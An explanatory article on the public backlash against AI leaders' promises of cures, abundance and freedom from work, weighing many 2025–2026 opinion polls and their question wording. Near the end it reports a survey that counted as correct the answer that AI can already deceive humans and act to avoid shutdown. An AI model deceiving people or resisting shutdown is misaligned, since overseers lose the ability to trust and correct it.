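# Public backlash against AI's promises of cures and abundance

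## What have AI leaders promised, and what is the objection?

The heads of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies defend the technology's rapid development by promising cures for disease, cheap and plentiful goods, and little need to work. Members of the US cabinet make much the same case. Meanwhile, Americans have grown warier of AI. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) cites surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, in which the share of US adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to half. Only 10% feel more excited than concerned. Most polling on the subject is American, so its findings may not hold elsewhere.

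An AI booster is someone who argues publicly that the benefits of advanced AI justify building it fast. The word is often used as an insult, but here it only describes a position. Some boosters also warn loudly about AI's dangers.

### The promises and their dates

The longest statement of the case is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It describes what the world might look like if everything goes right. Its central prediction is that AI will let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, counting from the arrival of "powerful AI". Amodei defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026 or take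 much longer.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or mRNA vaccines, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, and often could have made them years earlier, so he concludes that talent is scarce. If AI supplies that talent, he argues, the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold. He doubts that it could rise a hundredfold, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and experiments have to follow one another. He guesses that within 5 to 10 years, such AI could make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths and cases by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He adds that these guesses will almost certainly prove wrong in their details, and that cancer is likely the hardest of these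 diseases to eliminate fully.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, and shared a Nobel Prize for a program that predicts the structure of proteins. In an April 2025 interview with *60 Minutes*, he said the end of disease was within reach in about a decade and spoke of "radical abundance", meaning the elimination of scarcity (CBS News, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*). Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Hassabis used the phrase again in February 2026 and also expected a turbulent decade on the way to that abundance.

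Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ties his promises to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. In *The Gentle Singularity*, posted on 10 June 2025, he wrote that humanity was close to building it and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He argued that with both, and good government, people could in theory have anything else. But he said developers must first solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Altman defines it more broadly, as getting systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling at the expense of what they would prefer on reflection.

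US cabinet members have made similar claims. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an oil-industry conference in North Dakota on 21 May 2026: "What is AI going to do for me? Well, how about cure cancer?" He was defending data centers, the large computing sites that train and run AI, against complaints about water and electricity (Orledge, 2026, *Burgum touts AI data centers, calls Iran war ‘gift to the world’*). His example was a Mayo Clinic tool that finds signs of pancreatic cancer on scans before a tumour becomes visible, which is earlier diagnosis and not a cure. According to Gizmodo, he said again on Fox News that AI would cure cancer, after the hosts had asked about data centers and energy costs. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has been more careful, saying that AI could help make most cancers "manageable conditions" (quoted in Demsas, 2026, *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*).

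In a video for investors that Anthropic released on 10 November 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports the remark and the reply of Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, who called it impossible. Amodei had given a similar timeline in a 2024 essay, which said his list might come true in 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036, if powerful AI arrived early. But the essay allowed that some rare cancers would probably persist, and it counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI, which might be far off. The video left out those qualifications, though he still said "I think" and "if we do this right".

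### Cures, plenty and freedom from work

Boosters often promise several things at once. In one sentence of *Three Observations*, a post from early 2025, Altman imagined a world with astonishing economic growth that cures all diseases, leaves people more time with their families and lets them fully realise their creativity. Burgum has promised that AI will cure cancer and end "drudgery". These are different benefits, and one could arrive without the others. For example, a drug that prevents Alzheimer's would leave the labour market much as it was, and a government could pay everyone not to work without any medical breakthrough.

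A cure is the easiest of the promises to define, but the word can mean different things. Demsas points out that epidemiologists may count a cancer as cured when patients still alive after five years die no faster than anyone else, while a layperson may mean that the disease never returns.

Abundance, as promised, means that AI makes goods and services so cheap that scarcity largely ends. In Altman's account, robots build more robots and data centers build more data centers until the cost of intelligence falls close to the cost of electricity. Amodei is less sure. He wrote that he was more confident in AI's power to invent things than in its power to spread wealth, because an economy depends on people, laws and institutions that more intelligence does not easily change. He called 20% annual growth in poor countries a "dream scenario".

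Freedom from work is the most ambiguous promise, because boosters describe the end of jobs as both a benefit and a harm. Burgum speaks of an end to repetitive jobs. Altman lists "whole classes of jobs going away" among the hard parts, but trusts that a much richer world could afford new policies and that people would find new things to do. Amodei expects people to stay useful for a while, because a worker whose AI does 90% of a job can concentrate on the other 10%. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so capable and cheap that the current economic system stops making sense. He mentioned universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no work requirement, as probably a small part of the answer, but admitted that he had no clear answer.

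AI leaders put cures first in their sales pitch for several reasons. Amodei believes that extra intelligence achieves more in biology than in economics or politics, and that working drugs usually reach patients, whereas fear and regulation have held back technologies such as nuclear power. He also has a personal reason. On 19 November 2026, before Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke about a treatment that came too late for his father (Singh, 2026, *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*). Ruxandra Teslo, a critic and writer with a background in biology, offers another explanation in *Curing cancer won’t redeem AI* (2026). She argues that modern societies still have an "intact moral vocabulary" for health and the relief of physical suffering, but have grown unsure how to talk about dignity or purpose. People who otherwise disagree about AI can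 therefore agree on curing cancer. Her examples are Amodei, who worries about AI's risks, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who wants it built faster.

### The objection and its rivals

Teslo published her objection on 1 September 2026. She argues that people fear losing their purpose and their agency (the power to make the decisions that shape their own lives), and that a cure for cancer does nothing to relieve that fear. She considers curing disease a noble mission, but thinks a vague promise of it is not worth the "permanent deprecation of most humans' existence".

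She leaves open whether AI will cure cancer and whether anyone must give something up to get the cure. Other explanations of the backlash turn on points like these:

- Distrust: people may not believe the promise, and Amodei himself wrote in August 2026, as Constantin reported, that most people find talk of curing cancer deceptive.
- Unequal gains: people may believe in the benefits and expect others to get them, which fits the claim in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) that voters see AI as a new tool of a system already rigged for the elite.
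- A false choice: people may think they can have the cures without the rest, since, as Demsas notes, Hassabis's hopes for cancer rest on specialised tools for protein prediction and drug discovery, while Amodei's, in her reading, rest on AI that trains ever better AI.

The same person can hold all of these views, so a poll can tell them apart only if its questions do.

### How to read the polls

For a survey that Anthropic published in June 2026, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). To get a representative sample, one whose make-up matches the population's, YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity in each state. The analysts then weighted the answers so that people from under-represented groups counted for more and people from over-represented groups for less. Weighting corrects only for traits that pollsters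 measure. All the respondents belonged to an online panel, and if panel members like technology more than other people of the same age and education, the weights will not remove the difference.

The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from chance in who gets sampled. If pollsters repeated a survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within that distance of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, the margin is about 0.98/√*n*, or 2.2 percentage points for 2,000 people and 0.4 for Anthropic's 51,993. Anthropic reports a larger margin of 0.6 because YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states regardless of size, so the national total has to give people in small states much less weight. The margin for Wyoming alone is 9.1 points. Comparisons between groups are less certain than single results. If two groups have 1,000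 people each, the margin is about 3 points for each group's figure and more than 4 for the difference between them.

The form of a question can affect poll results by much more than the margin of error, which does not cover such effects. Anthropic asked people to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. It then showed them 20 possible harms and let them flag as many as they liked, and 64% worried about job loss. Anthropic warns that these numbers are not comparable, so they don't show that more Americans fear for jobs than hope for cures. Three picks spread over 17 hopes average under 18% each, so 48% is very high, and the other 52% may want cures too but have ranked three things above them. The question on harms had no such limit, and an answer of "somewhat worried" was enough to count.

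Agree/disagree questions have a different weakness, which Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes as acquiescence bias. Respondents tend to agree with whatever statement the pollster puts forward, especially if they are less educated or less informed. Pew recommends offering a choice between two opposing statements. Tick-all-that-apply lists also cause problems. Pew Research Center (2019) randomly gave half of 4,581 adults such a list and asked the other half a yes/no question about each item. Pew concluded that the yes/no form tends to produce more accurate answers, and now generally avoids tick-lists.

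A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its subject. In 2005 Pew found that 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured letting doctors "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide". Pollsters detect such effects by giving each version to a random half of the sample. Other wording changes alter the subject by adding something new to consider. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The subject of questions about an AI future also changes depending on whether they mention the loss of work alongside the cures.

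The order of questions also affects the answers. In December 2008, 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country when Pew had just asked them about President Bush, compared with 78% when it had not.

Who paid for a poll, and why, also matters. Blue Rose Research tests messages for Democrats, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours technology-led growth, sharply criticised its report on AI and the cost of living. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects mainly to a question that made respondents choose between helping American workers and giving tech companies incentives "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". The complaint is fair, because few people will pick an option described that way. ITIF also objects that Blue Rose led with the 69% who expect superintelligent AI to be mostly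 harmful and buried a near-even split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Those figures come from different questions, so both can be right. ITIF's dismissal of superintelligence as science fiction is weaker, given that Altman calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else.

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) centres on a poll, also run by Blue Rose, that asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans what they think of the futures that AI boosters describe. The margin of error for a sample of that size is at least 2 points, which is small enough that the wording of the questions matters more than sampling error.

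## Do people who dislike AI still want the cures?

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, yet most expect it to help medicine. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 US citizens that the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center ran between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Over the next ten years, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, and 17% expected the same for the United States. The same people answered both questions, so at least about 40% expected AI to help medical research without expecting it to help the country.

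These totals do not show whether the people who dislike AI most also hope for cures. In the same survey, 42% expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, and all of them could be among the 43% who did not expect good things for medical research. Breakdowns by age and by use of AI suggest that many people dislike AI and still hope for cures, although hope is weaker in the groups that dislike AI most.

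### Opinion of AI since 2021

Pew has asked the same question every year since 2021: does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally? As the question sheet from Pew Research Center (2026) shows, Pew varies the order of the first two answers, so that neither gains from always coming first. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), McClain and Park give these shares of people who feel more concerned than excited:

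| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Overall concern has hardly changed since then, partly because it has risen in one age group and fallen in another. It has climbed 16 points since 2024 among adults under 30. Among people aged 50 to 64, it has fallen 12 points since 2023, and they are now the least concerned age group. Excitement fell from 18% to 9% over the whole period.

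Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The rise was sharpest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47% in a single year. This group was 10 points less negative than adults overall in 2023 and 8 points more negative in 2026. Pew also found that young adults have become more negative about AI, but it found no temporary recovery in opinion, possibly because it asks about feelings while Gallup asks about harm and good.

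*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released in March and conducted by live telephone interviewers, found that 55% of 1,397 adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. The change therefore seems to have come more from undecided people making up their minds than from supporters changing sides. Quinnipiac's next poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found little further change, with 53% expecting more harm and 34% more good.

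The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results from two rounds of interviews, one in the spring and one in June and July. Of the 1,320 people in the second round, 1,241 had also taken part in the first. Over those four months, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance, but opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%.

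Three polls taken at different times in 2026 found that nearly two-thirds of adults thought AI was developing too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reports a figure of 63% from Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults. A YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* that ended on 1 June put it at 65%. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press news agency and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. In that poll, 64% said too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* by Labow (2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. Pew's newest figures, reported in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* by Park (2026), show that views worsened and worry about speed grew during the year, while young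 adults drove a rise in concern about the environment and education.

Headlines about how many Americans dislike AI differ much more, mainly because the questions do. An October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), found 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% calling it good, so almost everyone took a side. Pollsters who offered a middle answer got much lower figures for both:

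| Source and date | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Mixed or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Wire, October 2026 | AI's effect on society | 57% | 42% | about 1% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Effect on their daily lives | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Effect on them personally over 20 years | 31% | 23% | 46% |
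| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Effect on the US over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 43% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, but whether "most" Americans dislike AI depends on whether they could answer "both". Of the two questions about society, the one without a middle answer had a positive share 26 points higher than Pew's and a negative share 17 points higher. This suggests that people with mixed feelings lean slightly towards AI when they have to choose, but the evidence is weak because the polls were eight months apart and worded differently.

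A new monthly index from Axios, a news site, and CivicScience, a polling company, measures opinion of AI on six topics, including jobs, quality of life and data centers. It draws on an online survey of more than 7,300 adults between 1 and 26 October. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an overall score of 41.8 out of 100, which counts as negative. Only economic growth scored positively, with those who agreed that AI would speed it up outnumbering those who disagreed by 10 points. On creating jobs, the balance was 30 points negative. Part of the promise of abundance therefore does persuade people, who expect a bigger economy but are less sure that it will be a better one. When Annenberg asked about AI's effect on "the economy" rather than on growth, 19% expected a positive effect and 38% a negative one.

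### Use has risen while opinion has worsened

Over the same period, Americans took up AI quickly. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, and daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question between the two surveys. In Annenberg's surveys, however, the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% in spring 2026 to 16% in the summer, perhaps partly because of summer holidays.

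Frequent AI users tend to think better of it than people who don't use it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI's effect on the country to be positive and 29% expected it to be negative. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% were positive and 54% negative. Experience may win people over, or people who already like AI may use it more. But experience may not be enough, since Pew found that younger Americans use AI more than older ones, yet 48% of those under 30 expect it to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

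Separating personal benefit from social effect makes the two trends easier to reconcile. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users feel helped and one in ten feel harmed. The same survey found people more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on themselves. Someone can find a chatbot useful at work and still think the country would be better off if AI spread more slowly.

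### What people hope for and fear

In its two 2026 surveys, Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life. Medical research was the only one where more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%. The next best was the effectiveness of government services, with 24% positive and 31% negative. The figures were 12% and 58% for jobs, and 6% and 69% for privacy.

Democrats and Republicans were equally hopeful about AI's effect on medical research, at 57% each. Views differed more by age. Among people aged 65 and over, 63% expected a positive effect and 9% a negative one, compared with 43% and 25% of those under 30. Under-30s were also the age group most likely to expect AI to harm the country, at 53%. Heavy users of AI were the most hopeful about medical research (72%), and people who had not used it in the past month were the least hopeful (31%). Among these non-users, 27% expected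 a negative effect, but the sample included only 195 of them, so the gap between 31% and 27% could be due to chance.

Annenberg asked what people expect, which can differ from what they want. A person may badly want a cure for Alzheimer's but doubt that AI will find one. Anthropic's survey comes closer to measuring wants, because respondents chose their main hopes for AI. Curing diseases came first at 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities at 36%. Technological progress and making life easier tied for third at 23%. The top two hopes both concern health or physical limits on people's lives.

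Hopes that AI might replace human contact, such as by providing therapy or relieving loneliness, came last in Anthropic's list. Similarly, only 17% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to be good for mental health, while 48% expected it to be bad. Amodei's promise to investors therefore covered both cancer, where the public is hopeful, and mental illness, where it is not. The comparison is rough, since people asked about mental health may have been thinking of chatbots and social media rather than new psychiatric drugs.

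Job loss was the most common fear in every state, from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, and it worried Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%) about equally. More than half of respondents also worried that people would come to depend on AI to think for them (56%) and about misinformation (52%). The fear of dependence seems to be mostly about the future or about other people. Anthropic asked how much disruption respondents would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of those who worried about dependence expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not.

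Postgraduates were almost 10 points more likely to worry about job loss than people with a high school education or less. Anthropic points out that postgraduates' work overlaps more with what companies ask AI to do. But 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. Anthropic suggests that users may have learned to work alongside AI or may have seen its limits. Another possible reason is that people who have already lost their jobs no longer use AI at work, so they are not counted among the daily users.

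### Why hopes and fears need separate questions

Some people who hope for cures from AI also worry about jobs. If 48% of respondents to Anthropic's questions chose cures and 64% worried about jobs, at least 12% must have done both, because the two shares add up to 112%, and the overlap could be as high as 48%. The 16-point gap is therefore not a margin between two opposing camps. The two questions also differed in form, which makes the shares harder to compare.

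Quinnipiac asked the same people, in separate questions, how excited and how concerned they were about AI. 35% were at least somewhat excited and 80% were at least somewhat concerned. Because those figures add up to 115%, at least 15% of people must have been both, which is more than two-fifths of the excited group.

If a poll asks people to place AI on a single scale from "very harmful" to "very beneficial", someone who expects both enormous benefits and enormous dangers will end up near the middle, next to someone who thinks AI will change very little. Pew's main question has this problem, because the 37% who feel equally concerned and excited may include people who feel both strongly and people who feel neither.

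Researchers who study attitudes to AI often measure perceived benefits and perceived risks separately. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) shows why this matters. For the study, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI, from decision support that kills nobody to weapons that kill without human approval. Before collecting the data, the researchers publicly registered their predictions that people who saw benefits in AI would be more likely to support these uses and people who saw risks would be less likely to. Perceived benefits were more strongly associated with support than anything else they measured, but people who saw risks were also more likely to support these uses.

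Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people regard military AI as both dangerous and necessary. Researchers could not have found this with a single scale on which seeing more risk means seeing less benefit. The study shows only a correlation between the attitudes, and opinions about weapons may not carry over to medicine. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who see more dangers in AI will want fewer of its benefits.

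### Discovering cures and treating patients

Hope for AI in medical research does not extend to the doctor's office. In the June 2026 survey that also produced Pew's latest figures on concern about AI, 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). Opinion was split on whether AI would improve patients' health, and young adults had grown more pessimistic since 2022. About half of all adults thought it would damage the relationship between patients and doctors, although about three in ten thought it could make care easier to get.

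Quinnipiac got a similar result in March, when 45% expected AI to do more harm than good in health care and 43% expected the opposite. It then asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the tool alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both.

Burgum promoted AI with the example of the Mayo Clinic scan reader, a diagnostic tool, but Americans are much less comfortable with AI in diagnosis than they are hopeful about AI in research. A drug discovered with AI would still reach patients through a human doctor, and patients might never learn how the laboratory found it. Polls that ask about "AI in health care" combine research with patient care, so they understate support for AI in research and overstate support for AI in patient care.

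### Britain and other countries

Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked.

Hope and worry overlap even more clearly in Britain. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults online in December 2025. In answer to separate questions, 77% agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% that they felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. On a scale from more harms to more benefits, more respondents leaned towards benefits than harms. Men were consistently more positive than women.

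That 77% can't be compared directly with the 35% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were excited, because Enock and Margetts asked about chatbots, which people can try for themselves, while Quinnipiac asked about AI in general. Enock and Margetts also used an agree/disagree format, which is open to acquiescence bias. They matched their sample to the population on age, gender and region, but 93% of respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, and 59% had a university degree. People who use AI tend to think better of it, so the sample probably overstates British enthusiasm.

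An earlier British survey cited by Enock and Margetts found less favourable views. In 2025, 63% of the public thought chatbots of this kind were beneficial and 47% were concerned about them. The balance is still positive, which supports the view that Britain is friendlier to AI than the United States, but the British and American surveys used different questions, so the size of the difference is unknown. There is even less evidence on cures, because Enock and Margetts did not ask about them.

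### What people would give up for a cure

Respondents can choose "curing diseases" from a list of hopes without giving up anything except another item on the list. Neither Anthropic nor Annenberg asked whether people would accept job losses, higher electricity bills or faster development in return. Their results show that medical progress is the most popular thing AI could bring, but not how much people would give up for it.

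Some poll questions present a tradeoff between AI safety and speed, but none of them mentions medicine. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Respondents might have answered differently if the question had said that slower AI means later cures, or they might not have believed it. Pollsters could test whether that statement changes answers by adding it for a random half of the sample.

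In March, 65% of adults told Quinnipiac that they would oppose an AI data center in their community, and 24% said they would support one. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Burgum offers cures as a reason to accept these drawbacks. The poll did not test that argument, because the question did not mention cures.

Job losses from rapid AI development would also fall on different people from those most hopeful about its benefits. In Annenberg's spring survey, people aged 65 and over were among the most hopeful about medical research. They are also the age group most likely to suffer from cancer and Alzheimer's. Only 8% of them worried about losing their job or working hours to AI, and 73% were not working. Among people aged 30 to 49, 44% had that worry and 55% were hopeful about medical research. A high national figure for hope therefore partly reflects retired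 people, who can welcome the cures without risking a wage. Polls that describe the cures and the job losses in the same question come closer to measuring whether people think the cures are worth the lost work.

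## Would people accept the future if it went as promised?

People who tell pollsters they expect harm from AI may like the promised future but doubt that it will arrive. Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 US adults about outcomes that AI companies describe as success, and most disliked them. Teslo published the results on 28 November 2026. The poll is good evidence that many Americans object to the social changes boosters promise, but weak evidence about what they would accept in return for cures.

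### The November 2026 poll

Teslo reports these results:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| A world without work | 65% oppose it, 20% welcome it, 15% are unsure |
| Legal rights for AI | 72% oppose them |
| Major decisions | 68% want humans to make all of them |
| A future run by AI | 67% view it negatively |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| A button that would stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it |
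| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% want none to exist |

These majorities are too large to be due to chance. The figures also show that some people object more to AI being in charge than to AI being very capable. At least 14% of respondents rejected a world run by superintelligent AI but did not say that such AI should never exist.

Teslo calls this a rejection of "AI gone right". She argues that a world without work sounds wonderful in science fiction but looks different once people imagine living in it. She may be right, but we can't tell from a percentage how much respondents imagined before they answered, and some may have reacted to a few alarming words.

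None of these results involves a cure. Teslo limits her own conclusion to the "socio-economic dimension" of the promised future, and boosters could fairly reply that the results only show what people think of the losses when no cures are offered in return. Someone can oppose a world without work and still accept one if that were the only way to prevent Alzheimer's. A person who imagines the button stopping chatbots may answer differently from one who imagines it stopping cancer research. The headline results therefore do not test the central question of whether people would give up work or control to get the cures.

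The wording matters in other ways. Teslo summarizes the results in short phrases, and "a world without work" could mean a world where nobody has to work or one where nobody can find a job. Blue Rose has asked 12,000 Americans more detailed questions about that prospect, which Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Small changes in wording can also shift the numbers. A future run by AI and a world run by superintelligent AI are nearly the same idea, but the negative answers differ by 8 points.

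Teslo attributes the poll to Blue Rose itself, and she is not a neutral reporter of it. Seventeen days before her article on the poll, Teslo (2026) argued in *Handing over humanity* against "handover", the idea that humanity should entrust its future to a benevolent AI. In the poll article, she writes that there is a case for pausing development if the unpopular future follows directly from building AI at the current speed. Her views shape the comparisons she draws, though not the percentages. She notes that a life without work, at 20%, is only slightly more popular than the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, which 17% of voters supported in another poll. The comparison makes 20% sound very small, but the two questions are unrelated.

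Other polls found similar views on control and rights. About eight in ten adults in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll wanted AI kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Anthis and Ladak (2024) found that 38% of US adults in 2023 supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI able to have feelings. The other 62% did not, compared with the 72% who opposed rights for AI in Blue Rose's poll. The gap is modest given that one question assumed sentience and the surveys were three years apart.

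All of this evidence is American. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, warns that attitudes to AI can vary a lot between cultures and that its findings may not hold elsewhere.

### Rating the reasons one by one

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published a survey in October 2025 that asked about cures. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", which works on its own and matches skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks. They then rated reasons to build it and reasons not to, on a scale from "very good" to "very bad". Later they did the same for "superhuman AI", the survey's name for superintelligence.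 Each description ended with a statement that proponents expect large benefits and critics warn of serious risks.

The survey also scored people on how many of 16 questions they answered correctly about what AI can already do. A high score was 12 or more (24% of people) and a low score was 7 or fewer (15%). These are the shares who called each reason a good one:

| Reason | Kind of AI | All adults | High scorers | Low scorers |
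|---|---|---|---|---|
| For: curing diseases | Expert-level | 83% | 91% | 68% |
| For: eliminating dangerous jobs | Expert-level | 65% | 69% | 54% |
| For: creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | Superhuman | 66% | 71% | 54% |
| For: ending disease, aging and death | Superhuman | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Against: mass unemployment | Expert-level | 61% | 67% | 53% |
| Against: replacing human decision-making | Superhuman | 65% | 75% | 49% |
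| Against: potential extinction of humanity | Superhuman | 66% | 79% | 48% |

Curing diseases was the most popular reason in the survey, and only 8% called it a bad one. "Ending disease, aging and death" did much worse. Among people who scored highly on AI knowledge, support fell from 91% for curing diseases to 55% for the bigger promise. Some people may want cures without wanting to live forever. Others may have been reacting to the technology, because the survey paired the bigger promise with superhuman AI and described it in more alarming terms. Since the benefit and the technology changed together, their effects can't be separated. Still, boosters who go from promising cures to promising an end to death may lose supporters.

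Many people who liked the idea of cures also wanted companies to delay the technology or never build it. Of all adults, 17% thought companies should never build expert-level AI, and another 40% thought they should build it only once it was proven safe and controllable. Since 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to build it, at least 40% of adults must have thought so and also given one of those two answers. The views are compatible, because someone can see a good reason to build AI and a better reason to wait. But respondents rated each reason separately, and none of the published questions made them choose between cures and safety, work or control.

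For superhuman AI, 64% wanted companies to wait or never build it, and 30% of all adults chose "never". That is 15 points lower than the 45% in Blue Rose's poll who wanted no superintelligent agents to exist. The surveys were a year apart and AI companies had several public accidents in between, which could explain part of the gap. The 2025 survey also let people choose to wait until the technology was proven safe, which may have made them less likely to reject it outright.

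The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) leads with the larger figure of 64%, which combines people who would accept superhuman AI under certain conditions with people who never would. The institute has a stake in that reading. Three days after publishing the survey, it released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The survey had used similar language, sorting respondents by whether they were "bought in". In March 2026 the institute, along with trade unions, religious groups and campaigns such as Pause AI, backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The title of its podcast episode from 2 December 2026, *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*,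 shows its position on legal rights for AI.

The descriptions that respondents read were reasonably balanced. The survey's claim that people who know more about AI want more regulation is weaker. Its 16 knowledge questions included whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down, and the survey counted "yes" as correct for both. People who already thought AI was dangerous were therefore more likely to score high. The correlation between knowledge and caution may be real, but some of it comes from the scoring.

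### Did Blue Rose load its questions?

ITIF's attack on Blue Rose predates the November poll and concerns the firm's March 2026 report on AI and the cost of living. ITIF is right to object to a question that set workers against tech profits. Its other charges vary in strength, and readers can check them against the questions printed in Blue Rose's slides.

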